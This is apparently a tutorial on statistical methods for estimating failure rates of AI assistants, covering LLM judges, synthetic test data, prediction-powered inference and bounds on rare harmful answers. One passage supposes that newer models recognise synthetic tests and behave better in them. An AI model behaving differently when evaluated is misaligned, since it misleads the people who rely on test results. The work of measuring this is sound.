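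Experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses broadly matched the theory. Another method, prediction-powered inference, usually had more power than Feng and colleagues' test, though it gives less information about the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

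Feng and colleagues say their method guarantees control of false certification, but the theorem includes an error term that shrinks only as the calibration set gains failures and good answers. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare. If the calibration set has three failures and the judge catches all three, S(1 − S) is zero, and the test treats the sensitivity as exactly 100%. A judge that catches half of all failures would get this result one time in eight. Lee and colleagues' interval avoids this false certainty by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count.

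The test also treats the human labels as correct. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), two medically trained reviewers gave the same rating for accuracy of evidence in only 60% of 88 conversations. After resolving their disagreements, they rated 42 conversations "Strong" overall, whereas the judge rated 61 "Strong".

### Error rates measured on different outputs

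Lee and colleagues prove that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when failures are more common in the calibration set than in the test set, provided that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The company can't assume they are the same if it calibrates its judge on generated answers, which may be easier to label than the assistant's own.

The company should calibrate the judge on answers that the assistant itself gave, because the judge's error rates may differ on synthetic ones. Suppose its specificity is 99.5% on bland synthetic answers but 99% on the assistant's good answers. If it flags 1.09% of the assistant's answers and the company corrects for errors using the synthetic specificity, the company will calculate a failure rate of 0.66% when the true rate is 0.1%. If the judge's sensitivity is 90% on synthetic harmful answers but 70% on the assistant's harmful ones, the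 bound from a clean result will be 0.11% when it should be 0.14%.

Error rates can also differ between tested systems. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that this can happen even with identical prompts, because systems differ in style and length and the judge may react to those differences. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example with biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with an S + C − 1 of only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. The correction divides by this quantity, so small values magnify any mismatch in the error rates. With separate error rates for each model,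 the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which is too wide to show which model was better.

A scorer's errors can also bias comparisons between prompts given to the same system. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then pressed them in various ways. An automatic scorer marked the answers that made unsupported claims. Its overall accuracy was 92%, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on the prompt, though with only 48 answers per prompt, chance could explain much of that range. On 300 matched cases, the scorer marked 9.3 percentage points more answers when the user expressed confidence in the model than when the user neutrally asked it to reconsider. With reference labels from another model, the difference was only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

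In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that significance tests on raw judge scores gave too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect", presumably because a small consistent bias is more likely to produce a significant result when the scores contain little noise.

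### How much the choice of judge matters

The usual standard error also ignores the fact that another judge might have given different labels. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* uses the term *total evaluation error* for a measure that includes this variation. If the variance is A between cases, B between wordings of the judge's prompt and D between judges, a score from N cases, V wordings and M judges has a variance of

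A/N + B/V + D/M,

plus terms for interactions, such as two judges disagreeing about particular cases. More cases do nothing to reduce B/V or D/M.

The study applied this to 141 responses from a safety benchmark, labelled by three judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, disagreements about particular responses for 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt for under 0.5%. In this application and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the intervals should have been roughly two to three times as wide. On comparisons of chatbot answers, intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time once there were 2,000 comparisons. Using three judges and three prompts on the safety data would cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much.

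Three judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges vary. The method also measures consistency, not correctness, so three judges that all miss the same dosing error will appear perfectly reliable. Shared errors also limit majority voting. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that panels of judges improved accuracy less than independent votes would, because the judges' errors were correlated. By the design-effect formula, three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.5 independent judges.

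Judges with the same accuracy can also make opposite kinds of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested 60 judges, one for each combination of ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge marked 600 answers to difficult questions and could see the correct answer. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, though the reference labels came partly from agreement among the judges, which probably inflated these figures. But wrong answers marked as correct made up 81% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. Switching models changed that share by up to 56 percentage points.

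Suppose two judges label the same 1,000 answers, 100 of which are failures, and each mislabels 35. The first misses 28 failures and raises 7 false alarms, so it reports a failure rate of 7.9%. The second misses 18 failures and raises 17 false alarms, so it reports 9.9%. Both are 96.5% accurate, but their sensitivities are 72% and 82%. An evaluator who changes the judge or its prompt therefore has to measure the rates of missed failures and false alarms again, even if the accuracy stays the same.

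### When the generator writes the answer key

In many synthetic tests, the generator writes both the question and the expected answer. If that answer wrongly treats two tablets as safe to take together, even a judge that follows the key perfectly will fail the assistant for a correct warning and pass it for a harmful reassurance.

Let w be the share of questions with a wrong key, and r the share of those on which the tested system gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the system fails on a share p of the questions with correct keys, its measured failure rate is

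(1 − w)p + w(1 − r).

If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, an assistant that makes no mistakes would appear to fail 2% of the time, which is twenty times the company's tolerance. An assistant that fails on 1% of correctly keyed questions and never repeats the generator's mistakes would have a measured failure rate of 2.98%, and about two-thirds of its recorded failures would be errors in the key.

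*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) defends model-written keys by arguing that their errors affect all systems equally and so leave the rankings unchanged. This is true only if r is the same for every system. An assistant built on the same model as the generator might repeat half of its mistakes. Its measured error rate would then be 1.98%, one percentage point lower than that of an equally good competitor, and the advantage would come from questions it answered incorrectly.

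The benchmark's developers also looked for questions on which the strongest models scored poorly, since an answer key is more likely to be wrong when several strong models disagree with it. This check is sensible, but it can't find errors in the key that the strong models also make.

The company could have pharmacists check the key for every recorded failure. With 3,000 questions and the error rates above, they would check about 90 keys and find about 60 of them wrong. This would correct the false alarms but miss any harmful answer that matched a wrong key, so the pharmacists also need to check a random sample of the keys for answers that passed.

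## Using real cases to correct a synthetic estimate

Once the company has corrected its judge's labels, it knows how often the assistant fails on model-written conversations. The failure rate on real conversations may be higher or lower, and the synthetic results can't show which unless they are linked to real data. Methods for making this link differ in how much real data they need. The most demanding need thousands of real conversations, though people have to label only a few of them. The least demanding need no data from the current product, only results from earlier products.

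### Real conversations with a few human labels

Suppose the company opens the assistant to a limited group of users and collects 10,200 conversations. Pharmacists read 200 of them, chosen at random, and find a missing warning in 12 (6%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points). A judge reads all 10,200. It flags 16 of the 200 that the pharmacists read, including 10 of the 12 in which they found a missing warning. It also flags 7% of the other 10,000.

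*Prediction-powered inference*, a method from 2023, uses the judge's flags to adjust the pharmacists' figure. The judge flagged 8% of the labelled conversations but only 7% of the rest. Since the same judge read both groups, the labelled ones probably contained a few more failures than usual by chance, and 6% is probably slightly too high. The adjusted estimate is

h + λ(F − f),

where h is the failure rate the pharmacists found, f is the share of the same conversations that the judge flagged, F is the share it flagged among the unlabelled ones, and λ sets how much weight the judge gets. Because the pharmacists' 200 were a random selection, F and f are equal on average. The adjustment therefore adds no bias for any fixed λ, however bad the judge is.

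To choose λ, let H and J be the pharmacists' and the judge's labels for a single conversation, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. With n labelled and N unlabelled conversations, the variance of the estimate is

Var(H − λJ)/n + λ²Var(J)/N.

When N is very large, the second term approaches zero. Setting λ to Cov(H, J)/Var(J) minimizes the first term, leaving Var(H)(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of labels. The n labelled conversations are then as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) labelled conversations would be without a judge.

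In the example, ρ is 0.7 and the best λ is about 0.6. The estimate falls from 6% to 5.4% and its standard error from 1.7 points to 1.2. At this correlation, 200 labelled conversations combined with the judge's scores can give at most the precision of 200/0.51, or about 390, labelled conversations alone, no matter how many more the judge reads. With 1,000 unlabelled conversations instead of 10,000, they give the precision of about 340.

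The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels depends on how common failures are as well as on the judge. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the correlation is 0.85 when 5% of answers are failures, and 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give about the same precision as 740 labels alone. When 0.1% of answers are failures, the correlation falls to 0.27 and the same 200 labels give the precision of about 216. At that rate, there is also about an 80% chance that the 200 labeled conversations contain no failures.

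In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) measured the gain on three tasks. When they estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence in place of a judge, the estimates were as precise as if they had about 50% more labelled images. The gain was similar for models that predict the effects of mutations on a protein. For rankings of 20 chatbots based on people's choices between pairs of answers, it was 20% to 35%, depending on the judge. By the formula for a mean, these gains correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

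The labelled and unlabelled conversations have to come from the same population. Suppose the company used synthetic conversations as its unlabelled set, and the judge flagged 4% of them. The formula would then subtract 0.6 × 4, or 2.4 points, from the pharmacists' 6%. That subtraction is meant to correct for luck in choosing the 200, but here the judge flagged fewer conversations because they were synthetic. Boyeau and colleagues warn that their intervals may be invalid when the populations differ. The inputs in their experiments were real, despite the words "synthetic data" in the paper's subtitle.

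### When the judge is no better than the model it marks

Developers often have to test a model that is as capable as any available judge. This limits how many labels the judge can save.

When questions have two possible answers, the judge can answer each question itself and flag a failure if the tested model's answer differs. If each is right with probability p, the judge is most useful when it is right on every question the tested model gets wrong, because it then catches every failure. But the judge makes as many mistakes as the tested model, and in this case they all fall on questions the tested model got right, so half of the judge's flags are false alarms.

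In this best case, ρ² is 1 − 1/(2p), so n labels are worth 2p × n. This is always less than 2n, so the judge saves less than half of the labels. If both models are right 90% of the time, 200 labels are worth at most 360. If the judge repeats half of the tested model's mistakes, they are worth about 250.

The limit doesn't apply when grading an answer is easier than producing one. If pharmacists list the warnings each answer must contain, a fairly weak judge can check answers against that list and may be right much more often than the assistant.

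### Deciding how far to trust the judge

A badly chosen λ can make estimates worse than ignoring the predicted labels, as Boyeau and colleagues found when they set λ to 1 in the protein experiment. Their intervals are also large-sample approximations, which may be inaccurate with few labels.

Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, address both problems with a test based on betting. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the failure rate is below a tolerance t. After each labelled case, the stake is multiplied by

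1 − b(x − t),

where x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and b is the size of the bet. With a tolerance of 5% and a b of 0.5, each pass multiplies the stake by 1.025 and each failure multiplies it by 0.525. If the true failure rate is 5%, the gains and losses cancel on average, and if it is higher, the stake tends to shrink. The chance that an unacceptable system ever brings the stake to 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who approves a system only when the stake reaches 20 has a false-approval rate of at most 5%, with any number of labels.

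To use a judge, Park and colleagues replace x with a version adjusted by the judge's labels, as in prediction-powered inference. They divide the starting stake equally among ten bettors who rely on the judge to different degrees, from not at all to completely. The bettors whose reliance is most suitable end up with most of the money. One bettor ignores the judge, so their total money is always at least a tenth of what the evaluator would have had without a judge.

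In a simulation with a 10% failure rate, most of the money ended up with a λ of about 0.9 when the judge agreed with people 99% of the time, 0.5 at 90% agreement and 0 at 70%. Park and colleagues also looked for the smallest compressed version of a Llama model that lost no more than 10% in performance on trivia questions. With accurate judges, their method approved smaller versions than human labels alone did, and with the least accurate judge it did about as well. Park and colleagues prove that their method needs no more labels than the alternatives, but only when the evaluator demands a sufficiently low error rate.

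### Synthetic conversations and a small real sample

Suppose instead that the company has only the 200 real conversations the pharmacists read, along with 50,000 independent synthetic ones. The failure rate is 6% on the real conversations and 3% on the synthetic ones, after correcting the labels. An obvious correction is to measure the gap and add it to the synthetic rate:

3% + (6% − 3%) = 6%.

The synthetic rate cancels out, leaving the real failure rate with the same standard error of 1.7 points, so the 50,000 synthetic conversations add nothing. Prediction-powered inference avoids this because each labelled conversation has two labels, and the judge's labels help show whether that sample has unusually many or few failures by chance. The synthetic conversations here can't do this because they have no connection with any of the 200 real ones.

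The company could average the two rates instead, but the right weights depend on the size of the gap. If the gap is one point, the best average weights the real rate at 26% and has a typical error of about 0.9 points. If the company uses that weight and the gap is actually three points, the typical error is about 2.3 points, which is larger than the error from using the 200 real conversations alone. Estimating the gap from the same 200 conversations helps little, because that estimate also has a standard error of 1.7 points.

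Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, connect synthetic texts to real ones by generating each synthetic text from a particular real one. The company could show the generator one real conversation at a time and ask for a similar one. If the assistant fails more often on the synthetic counterparts of the 200 labelled conversations than on those of the other 10,000, the labelled conversations were probably harder than average. The method estimates how well results on the counterparts predict the human labels, and adjusts the estimate from the human labels accordingly. If the results don't predict the labels at all, the adjusted estimate is no worse than one from human labels alone, at least in large samples.

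This approach needs a large collection of unlabelled real texts as well as the labelled ones. Byun and colleagues tested it on eight regression problems from social science, such as whether hedging makes an online request seem more polite. It had the lowest mean squared error on all eight, and cut the error by more than half in some cases when few texts had labels. Adding synthetic texts also worked better than only having the model label the real ones. The guarantee holds only for large samples, and Byun and colleagues caution that the intervals may miss the true value too often when labels are very scarce.

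Results from earlier tasks can also help determine how much weight to give synthetic cases. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference*, tested this on 235 questions from an international values survey. They treated each question as if only 10, 30 or 50 people had answered it, then added as many as 200 answers from a language model, giving each synthetic answer a weight between 0 and 1. For each weight, they used past questions to find how many synthetic answers they could add before the 90% intervals missed the human average too often. On new questions, the intervals contained the human average more than 90% of the time and were 34% to 53% narrower than intervals from the human answers alone.

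The comparison favors the method because the intervals from real answers were extremely wide to begin with. Huang and Wang used a formula that is valid for any sample size, and with ten answers on a scale from −1 to 1, its interval covers practically the whole scale. With 50 answers and a standard deviation of 0.5, it extends 0.54 either side of the average, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary interval. Even after a 44% reduction, it is more than twice as wide as the ordinary interval from the same answers. The theoretical guarantee is also weak with only 141 past questions for calibration. The guaranteed coverage is at most about 69%, although the observed coverage was much better.

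### Estimating the gap from earlier products

Before launch, the company has no real conversations with its medicines assistant. But suppose it has already released 49 other assistants, and for each it has failure rates on both real and synthetic conversations. The method that Tan and Zrnic propose uses the earlier gaps to put limits on the new one:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for the new assistant's failure rate on synthetic conversations, with a 0.5% chance of error. Suppose it runs from 2.8% to 3.2%.
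2. For each earlier assistant, calculate a confidence interval for the real failure rate minus the synthetic one, again with a 0.5% chance of error.
3. Allow a further 4% chance of error for using old gaps to predict a new one, 2% on each side. With 49 earlier assistants, this means taking the lowest of the 49 lower ends and the highest of the 49 upper ends. Suppose these are −1.5 and +4 points.
4. Add the limits to the interval from the first step, which gives 1.3% to 7.2%.

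The three chances of error add up to 5%, so the final interval has at least 95% coverage. Tan and Zrnic prove this under a condition they call *task exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the tasks, together with their data, would not change the probability of any pattern of results. The new assistant's gap is then equally likely to have any rank among the 50, so it has a 1 in 50 chance of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest, which accounts for the 4% in step three.

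The same reasoning gives the minimum number of earlier tasks. With T earlier tasks, the chance that the new gap is the lowest or the highest is 2/(T + 1), so an evaluator who allows a 5% chance of error at this step needs at least 39. With fewer, even an interval spanning all the earlier gaps would have more than a 5% chance of missing the new one, so the interval has to be infinite. The company would need only 19 if it wanted just an upper bound on the failure rate, because it could put the whole 5% on one side.

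At the minimum number of tasks, a single unusual product can determine the interval's upper or lower limit. The intervals tend to be wide. Tan and Zrnic simulated 40 earlier tasks in which the gaps averaged 5 points with a standard deviation of 10. Their 90% intervals averaged 51 points wide and contained the true value 99% of the time. Intervals that treated the synthetic data as real were 3 points wide and contained the true value 13% of the time. When the gaps had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the new intervals were still 26 points wide.

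Even a perfect record on earlier products may not be enough to show that a new product's rate of harmful answers is within the company's limit. If each earlier assistant had given no harmful answers in 3,000 real conversations, the interval for its gap would still reach at least 0.1 percentage points. Adding 0.1 points to an upper bound of 0.1% from a synthetic test with no harmful answers gives 0.2%, twice the limit.

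If the company also has some real conversations, it can calculate one interval from those and another from the earlier products, then keep only the overlap. The 200 real conversations give a 95% interval of 2.7% to 9.3% and the earlier products give 1.3% to 7.2%, so the overlap is 2.7% to 7.2%. Either interval could miss the true value, so the overlap's coverage is at least 90% instead of 95%.

### Whether old gaps predict new ones

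Tan and Zrnic tested the method on about 281,000 comparisons from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. They aimed to estimate how often each of 73 models wins, using votes predicted by a trained model in place of human votes. They left out one model at a time and used the others as the earlier tasks. The 90% intervals contained the human result for all 73 models, with a median width of 6.7 points. Intervals that treated the predicted votes as real contained the human result for only 19% of the models.

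A simpler version of the method predicts what a human vote of the same size would have shown, instead of the underlying win rate. It needs no separate intervals for the earlier gaps. Its intervals had a median width of 3.2 points and contained the vote result for 91.8% of models, close to the intended 90%.

This is good evidence that past gaps can correct an automated judge. We can learn little from it about synthetic inputs, because people wrote the prompts and the answers came from the tested models themselves. The test also used newer models to calibrate the results for older ones, which is impossible for a model that has just come out.

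Two experiments with simulated survey respondents used earlier data to correct later estimates. In one, Tan and Zrnic used the gaps between simulated and human answers to a 2016 American election survey to correct GPT-3.5's simulated answers for 2020. Their intervals, meant to have 85% coverage, contained the human average for 97% of 33 combinations of question and political group. The median width was 30 points on a 100-point scale. But the combinations and the model were the same for both years, and the company's earlier assistants would match its new one much less closely.

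Exchangeability is hard to defend when both the tested systems and the generators change within months. If the generator changes, the company can use the new one to write synthetic conversations for the earlier products and run the old assistants on them, provided it still has access to the old models. Changes in the tested systems are harder to deal with. If newer models are better at recognising synthetic tests and behave better in them, each new gap may be larger than all the earlier ones, which would happen only 2% of the time under exchangeability.

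Tan and Zrnic offer a weighted version that relies more on recent or similar tasks. The guaranteed coverage falls by an amount that depends on how far the tasks are from being exchangeable, which the company usually can't measure. Weighting also increases the number of tasks needed. For a two-sided interval to be finite with 5% allowed for this step, the weights must add up to at least 39, and no weight can exceed 1. If the latest earlier task has a weight of 1 and each older one counts 5% less than the next, the weights never add up to more than 20, so the interval would be infinite however many products the company had released.

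Even with exchangeable tasks, the guarantee is an average over tasks. If questions about medicines differ from the others in some important way, intervals could be right for 95% of a company's products and still be reliably wrong for medicines. Treating categories of question as the tasks would make it easier to find 39 tasks, but a category often lacks real data because it is rare or dangerous, so it is unlikely to resemble a randomly chosen category.

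### How many people a simulated sample is worth

Huang and colleagues also use past tasks, to find how many simulated answers they can generate before the intervals miss the human average too often. They adjust this number for the extra width they build into each interval and call the result the *effective human sample size*. It is as if the model contained a fixed group of people and passed each question to one of them at random. Asking more questions would show more precisely what that group thinks, but wouldn't make the group larger.

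They measured the effective sample size for eight models. On 385 questions about social and political opinions, GPT-4o did best, at about 58 people. A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. On 412 school maths questions, where the models had to imitate pupils and their mistakes, all eight were worth about 20 people or fewer. These results apply to particular models, prompts and subjects, so the company can't assume that its generator is worth 58 real users.

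Huang and colleagues centre their interval on the simulated average, so unlike Tan and Zrnic, they have to cap the number of simulated answers. If a model overestimates support by ten points on every question, Huang and colleagues need an interval that extends at least ten points in both directions, while Tan and Zrnic can subtract the ten points. Tan and Zrnic's advantage mostly disappears when the model is as likely to underestimate support as to overestimate it.

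Capping the sample doesn't require a strict minimum number of past questions, but the coverage guarantee weakens with fewer questions. An interval designed for 95% coverage is guaranteed about 86% with 231 past questions, roughly the number Huang and colleagues used for opinions, and about 72% with 39.

### Choosing between real and synthetic cases

If the company wants to state a failure rate and can obtain real conversations, it should usually pay for those first. Having pharmacists read another 200 real conversations would halve the variance of its estimate. Another 50,000 synthetic conversations would not change it unless the company could pair them with real ones or justify an assumption about how the synthetic and real failure rates differ.

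The company then has to divide its budget between pharmacists and the judge. If a pharmacist's label costs c times as much as a judge's, the most efficient number of conversations for the judge to read per human label is

√(cρ² / (1 − ρ²)).

Suppose c is 100. If the correlation is 0.7, the judge should read about ten conversations for each one that a pharmacist reads. The variance is then 38% lower than if the company had spent the whole budget on pharmacists. When 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful, the correlation is 0.27 and the judge reduces the variance by only 2%, so the company might as well not use it.

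Synthetic conversations are a better choice when the company wants to find faults or compare two versions, or when real cases are too rare or dangerous to wait for. If one real conversation in 5,000 concerns a child's overdose, the company would need about a million conversations to collect 200 such cases. A generator can write 200 of these scenarios before launch, and pharmacists can check every answer without anyone coming to harm.

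Finally, the company should keep the real conversations and a working copy of the assistant from every product it releases, as far as privacy rules allow. Storing them costs little, and without them the company can't use earlier gaps to correct the estimate for a new product.

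## Bounding rare failures

When only 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, a few hundred real conversations will probably contain no harmful answers. A test with no failures is still evidence that the assistant doesn't fail often, because an assistant that did would probably have failed at least once during the test.

### The rule of three

Suppose the company has replaced its 150 scenarios with 3,000 separate ones, and pharmacists confirm that none of the answers is harmful. If the assistant's failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

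(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is nearly −p. The logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00, so p is about 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*.

With 3,000 conversations, the exact bound is 0.0998%, just under the company's tolerance of 1 in 1,000. The bound applies only to conversations the generator could write, so the real failure rate could still exceed the tolerance because of the generator gap.

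If the test finds x failures, the bound is the p that solves

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to x, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. One failure gives a bound of about 4.74/n and two failures give about 6.30/n. The table shows how many independent cases an evaluator needs to support each claim.

| Claim (95% confidence) | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
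|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| At most 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.00 million | 4.74 million | 6.30 million |

The evaluator has to choose the allowed number of failures before the test. Someone who plans for no failures in 2,995 cases, sees one and then continues to 4,742 cases gives the assistant two chances to pass. An assistant that fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 cases would pass this test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

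### Why a safe system can fail the test

A test that allows no failures rejects many good systems. Suppose the tolerance is one failure in 1,000 conversations and the assistant fails only once in 10,000. Its chance of failing at least once in 3,000 conversations, and so being rejected, is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 26%. To have at least an 80% chance of passing, an assistant must fail no more than about once in 13,400 conversations.

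Larger tests that allow some failures are less likely to reject good systems. Each test below has at most a 5% chance of passing an assistant that fails 1 time in 1,000.

| Test | Chance that an assistant failing 1 in 10,000 passes | Chance that an assistant failing 1 in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| At most 1 in 4,742 | 92% | 31% |
| At most 2 in 6,294 | 97% | 39% |
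| At most 12 in 19,440 | nearly 100% | 82% |

Synthetic conversations cost little, but pharmacists have to read the answers. The largest of these tests has 19,440 answers, which would take them 972 hours at three minutes each. If the company expects its assistant to be only about twice as safe as the tolerance requires, it should plan for those hours, because the assistant would probably fail a smaller test.

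### Which interval to use near zero

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors around the estimate relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few failures. Two common alternatives are the Wilson interval and the Clopper–Pearson interval. The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated at p rather than at the observed rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated directly from binomial probabilities, like the upper bound above.

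| Failures in 3,000 | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.128% | 0% to 0.123% |
| 1 | −0.032% to 0.099% | 0.006% to 0.189% | 0.001% to 0.186% |
| 3 | −0.013% to 0.213% | 0.034% to 0.294% | 0.021% to 0.292% |

If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the normal interval contains it only 80% of the time. Nearly all the misses make the system look safer than it is, because the test produces zero or one failure 20% of the time, and the whole interval then lies below the tolerance. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 97% of the time and the Clopper–Pearson interval 99%.

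The two-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound for zero failures is 0.123% here, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 in the formula. A company that only needs an upper bound can put the whole 5% on one side, which lowers the bound to 0.0998%, as long as it decides to do so beforehand.

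The Wilson method is less suitable for a one-sided safety claim. With no failures in 3,000 cases, its one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.090%. But an assistant that fails 0.095% of the time would still have a 5.8% chance of no failures in 3,000 cases, so the bound is slightly too low for 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson bound always provides at least 95% confidence, although it's often higher than necessary.

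### Drugs, flight software and self-driving cars

Drug regulators have long had to deal with the limits of trials that find no cases of a side effect. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none of them suffers liver failure. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If it is 1 in 10,000, there was a 74% chance that the trials would produce no cases, and about 100 of every million people who take the drug will suffer liver failure. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, and can add warnings or withdraw the drug.

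The medicines company could do the same. If pharmacists read 3,000 random real conversations each month and find nothing harmful for ten months, the upper bound falls to about 1 in 10,000. Because the conversations are real, there is no generator gap. The company can combine the months only if the assistant and how people use it stay much the same.

Testing alone cannot show that flight software is reliable enough. Aviation authorities expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. A year of testing without a failure supports only the claim that failures occur less than about once in 2,900 hours. The test conditions would also have to resemble real flights. Engineers therefore rely on evidence about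 how the software was designed and built as well as on tests.

Self-driving cars have a similar problem. Suppose people cause one death per 100 million miles of driving, which is roughly the American rate. To show that self-driving cars are no worse, they would have to drive 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 30 miles an hour around the clock would need more than 11 years. Even if the cars were twice as safe as people, there would be a 78% chance of at least one death in those 300 million miles.

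*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) examines ways to reduce the driving required. One is to concentrate on routes where failures are more likely, but the paper warns that the result is questionable if the routes are chosen based on a correlation with failures without an established causal link. Another is to measure how close cars come to crashing and estimate the probability of a collision from the near misses. Researchers have adapted both methods to language models.

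### Importance sampling

An evaluator using ordinary sampling needs about a million answers to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. *Importance sampling* can reduce this number. The evaluator draws answers from a different distribution, called the *proposal*, in which failures are common, then weights each failure to correct for how much more often it appears under the proposal.

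Let P(y) be the probability that the tested model gives answer y, Q(y) the probability under the proposal, and h(y) equal to 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. With N answers from the proposal, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ).

Over many samples, this estimate averages to the true rate. Each answer appears with probability Q(y) and is weighted by P(y)/Q(y), so Q(y) cancels and leaves P(y). This works only if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can.

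Suppose an assistant can give two harmful answers to a particular question about medicines. It gives a wrong dose 2 times in 10,000 and overlooks a drug interaction 8 times in 10,000, so its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A proposal gives the same two answers 10% and 40% of the time, so both have a weight of 0.002. A sample of 100 answers from the proposal will contain about 50 harmful ones, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002/100, or 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. Sampling from the assistant itself would take about 100,000 answers to match that standard error.

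Suppose another proposal gives the wrong dose 49.9% of the time and overlooks the interaction 0.1% of the time. Half of its answers are still harmful, but the weights are 0.0004 for the wrong dose and 0.8 for the interaction. In about 90% of samples of 100, the interaction error never appears and the estimate is about 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. When the error does appear, it adds 0.8 percentage points, and the estimate is about eight times the true rate.

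Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem *under-coverage*. They show that the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true failure rate, is

[(1 − r) + D] / (N × r),

where r is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful. D measures how far the mix of harmful answers differs from the tested model's own mix. It is zero when the two mixes match. In the example, D is about 319 for the second proposal, which therefore needs about 640 times as many answers as the first. It is only 1.6 times as efficient as sampling from the assistant directly.

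An evaluator usually can't detect under-coverage from the sample. In the 90% of samples that contain only wrong doses, all the weights are equal and the calculated standard error is tiny. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can't show that the proposal covers failures nobody has seen.

### Rare answers and rare questions

The weights require P(y), which is available for answers but usually not for questions. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the exact probability of the whole answer to a fixed question. The evaluator needs access to these probabilities, which a developer has but an outside tester may not.

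For rare questions, P would be how often the public asks each one, which nobody knows. If a model generates the questions, its probabilities can serve as the weights. The estimate then applies only to the generator's questions, so the gap between those and the public's questions remains.

Even for a single question, an evaluator learns little from one answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to produce estimates similar to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. In some cases, 500 answers were enough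 to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, whereas an ordinary sample of that size would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

Angell and colleagues also had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One request had less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, but its most dangerous rewording had a 19% chance. A precise estimate for one wording of a question about paracetamol could therefore be badly wrong for another wording.

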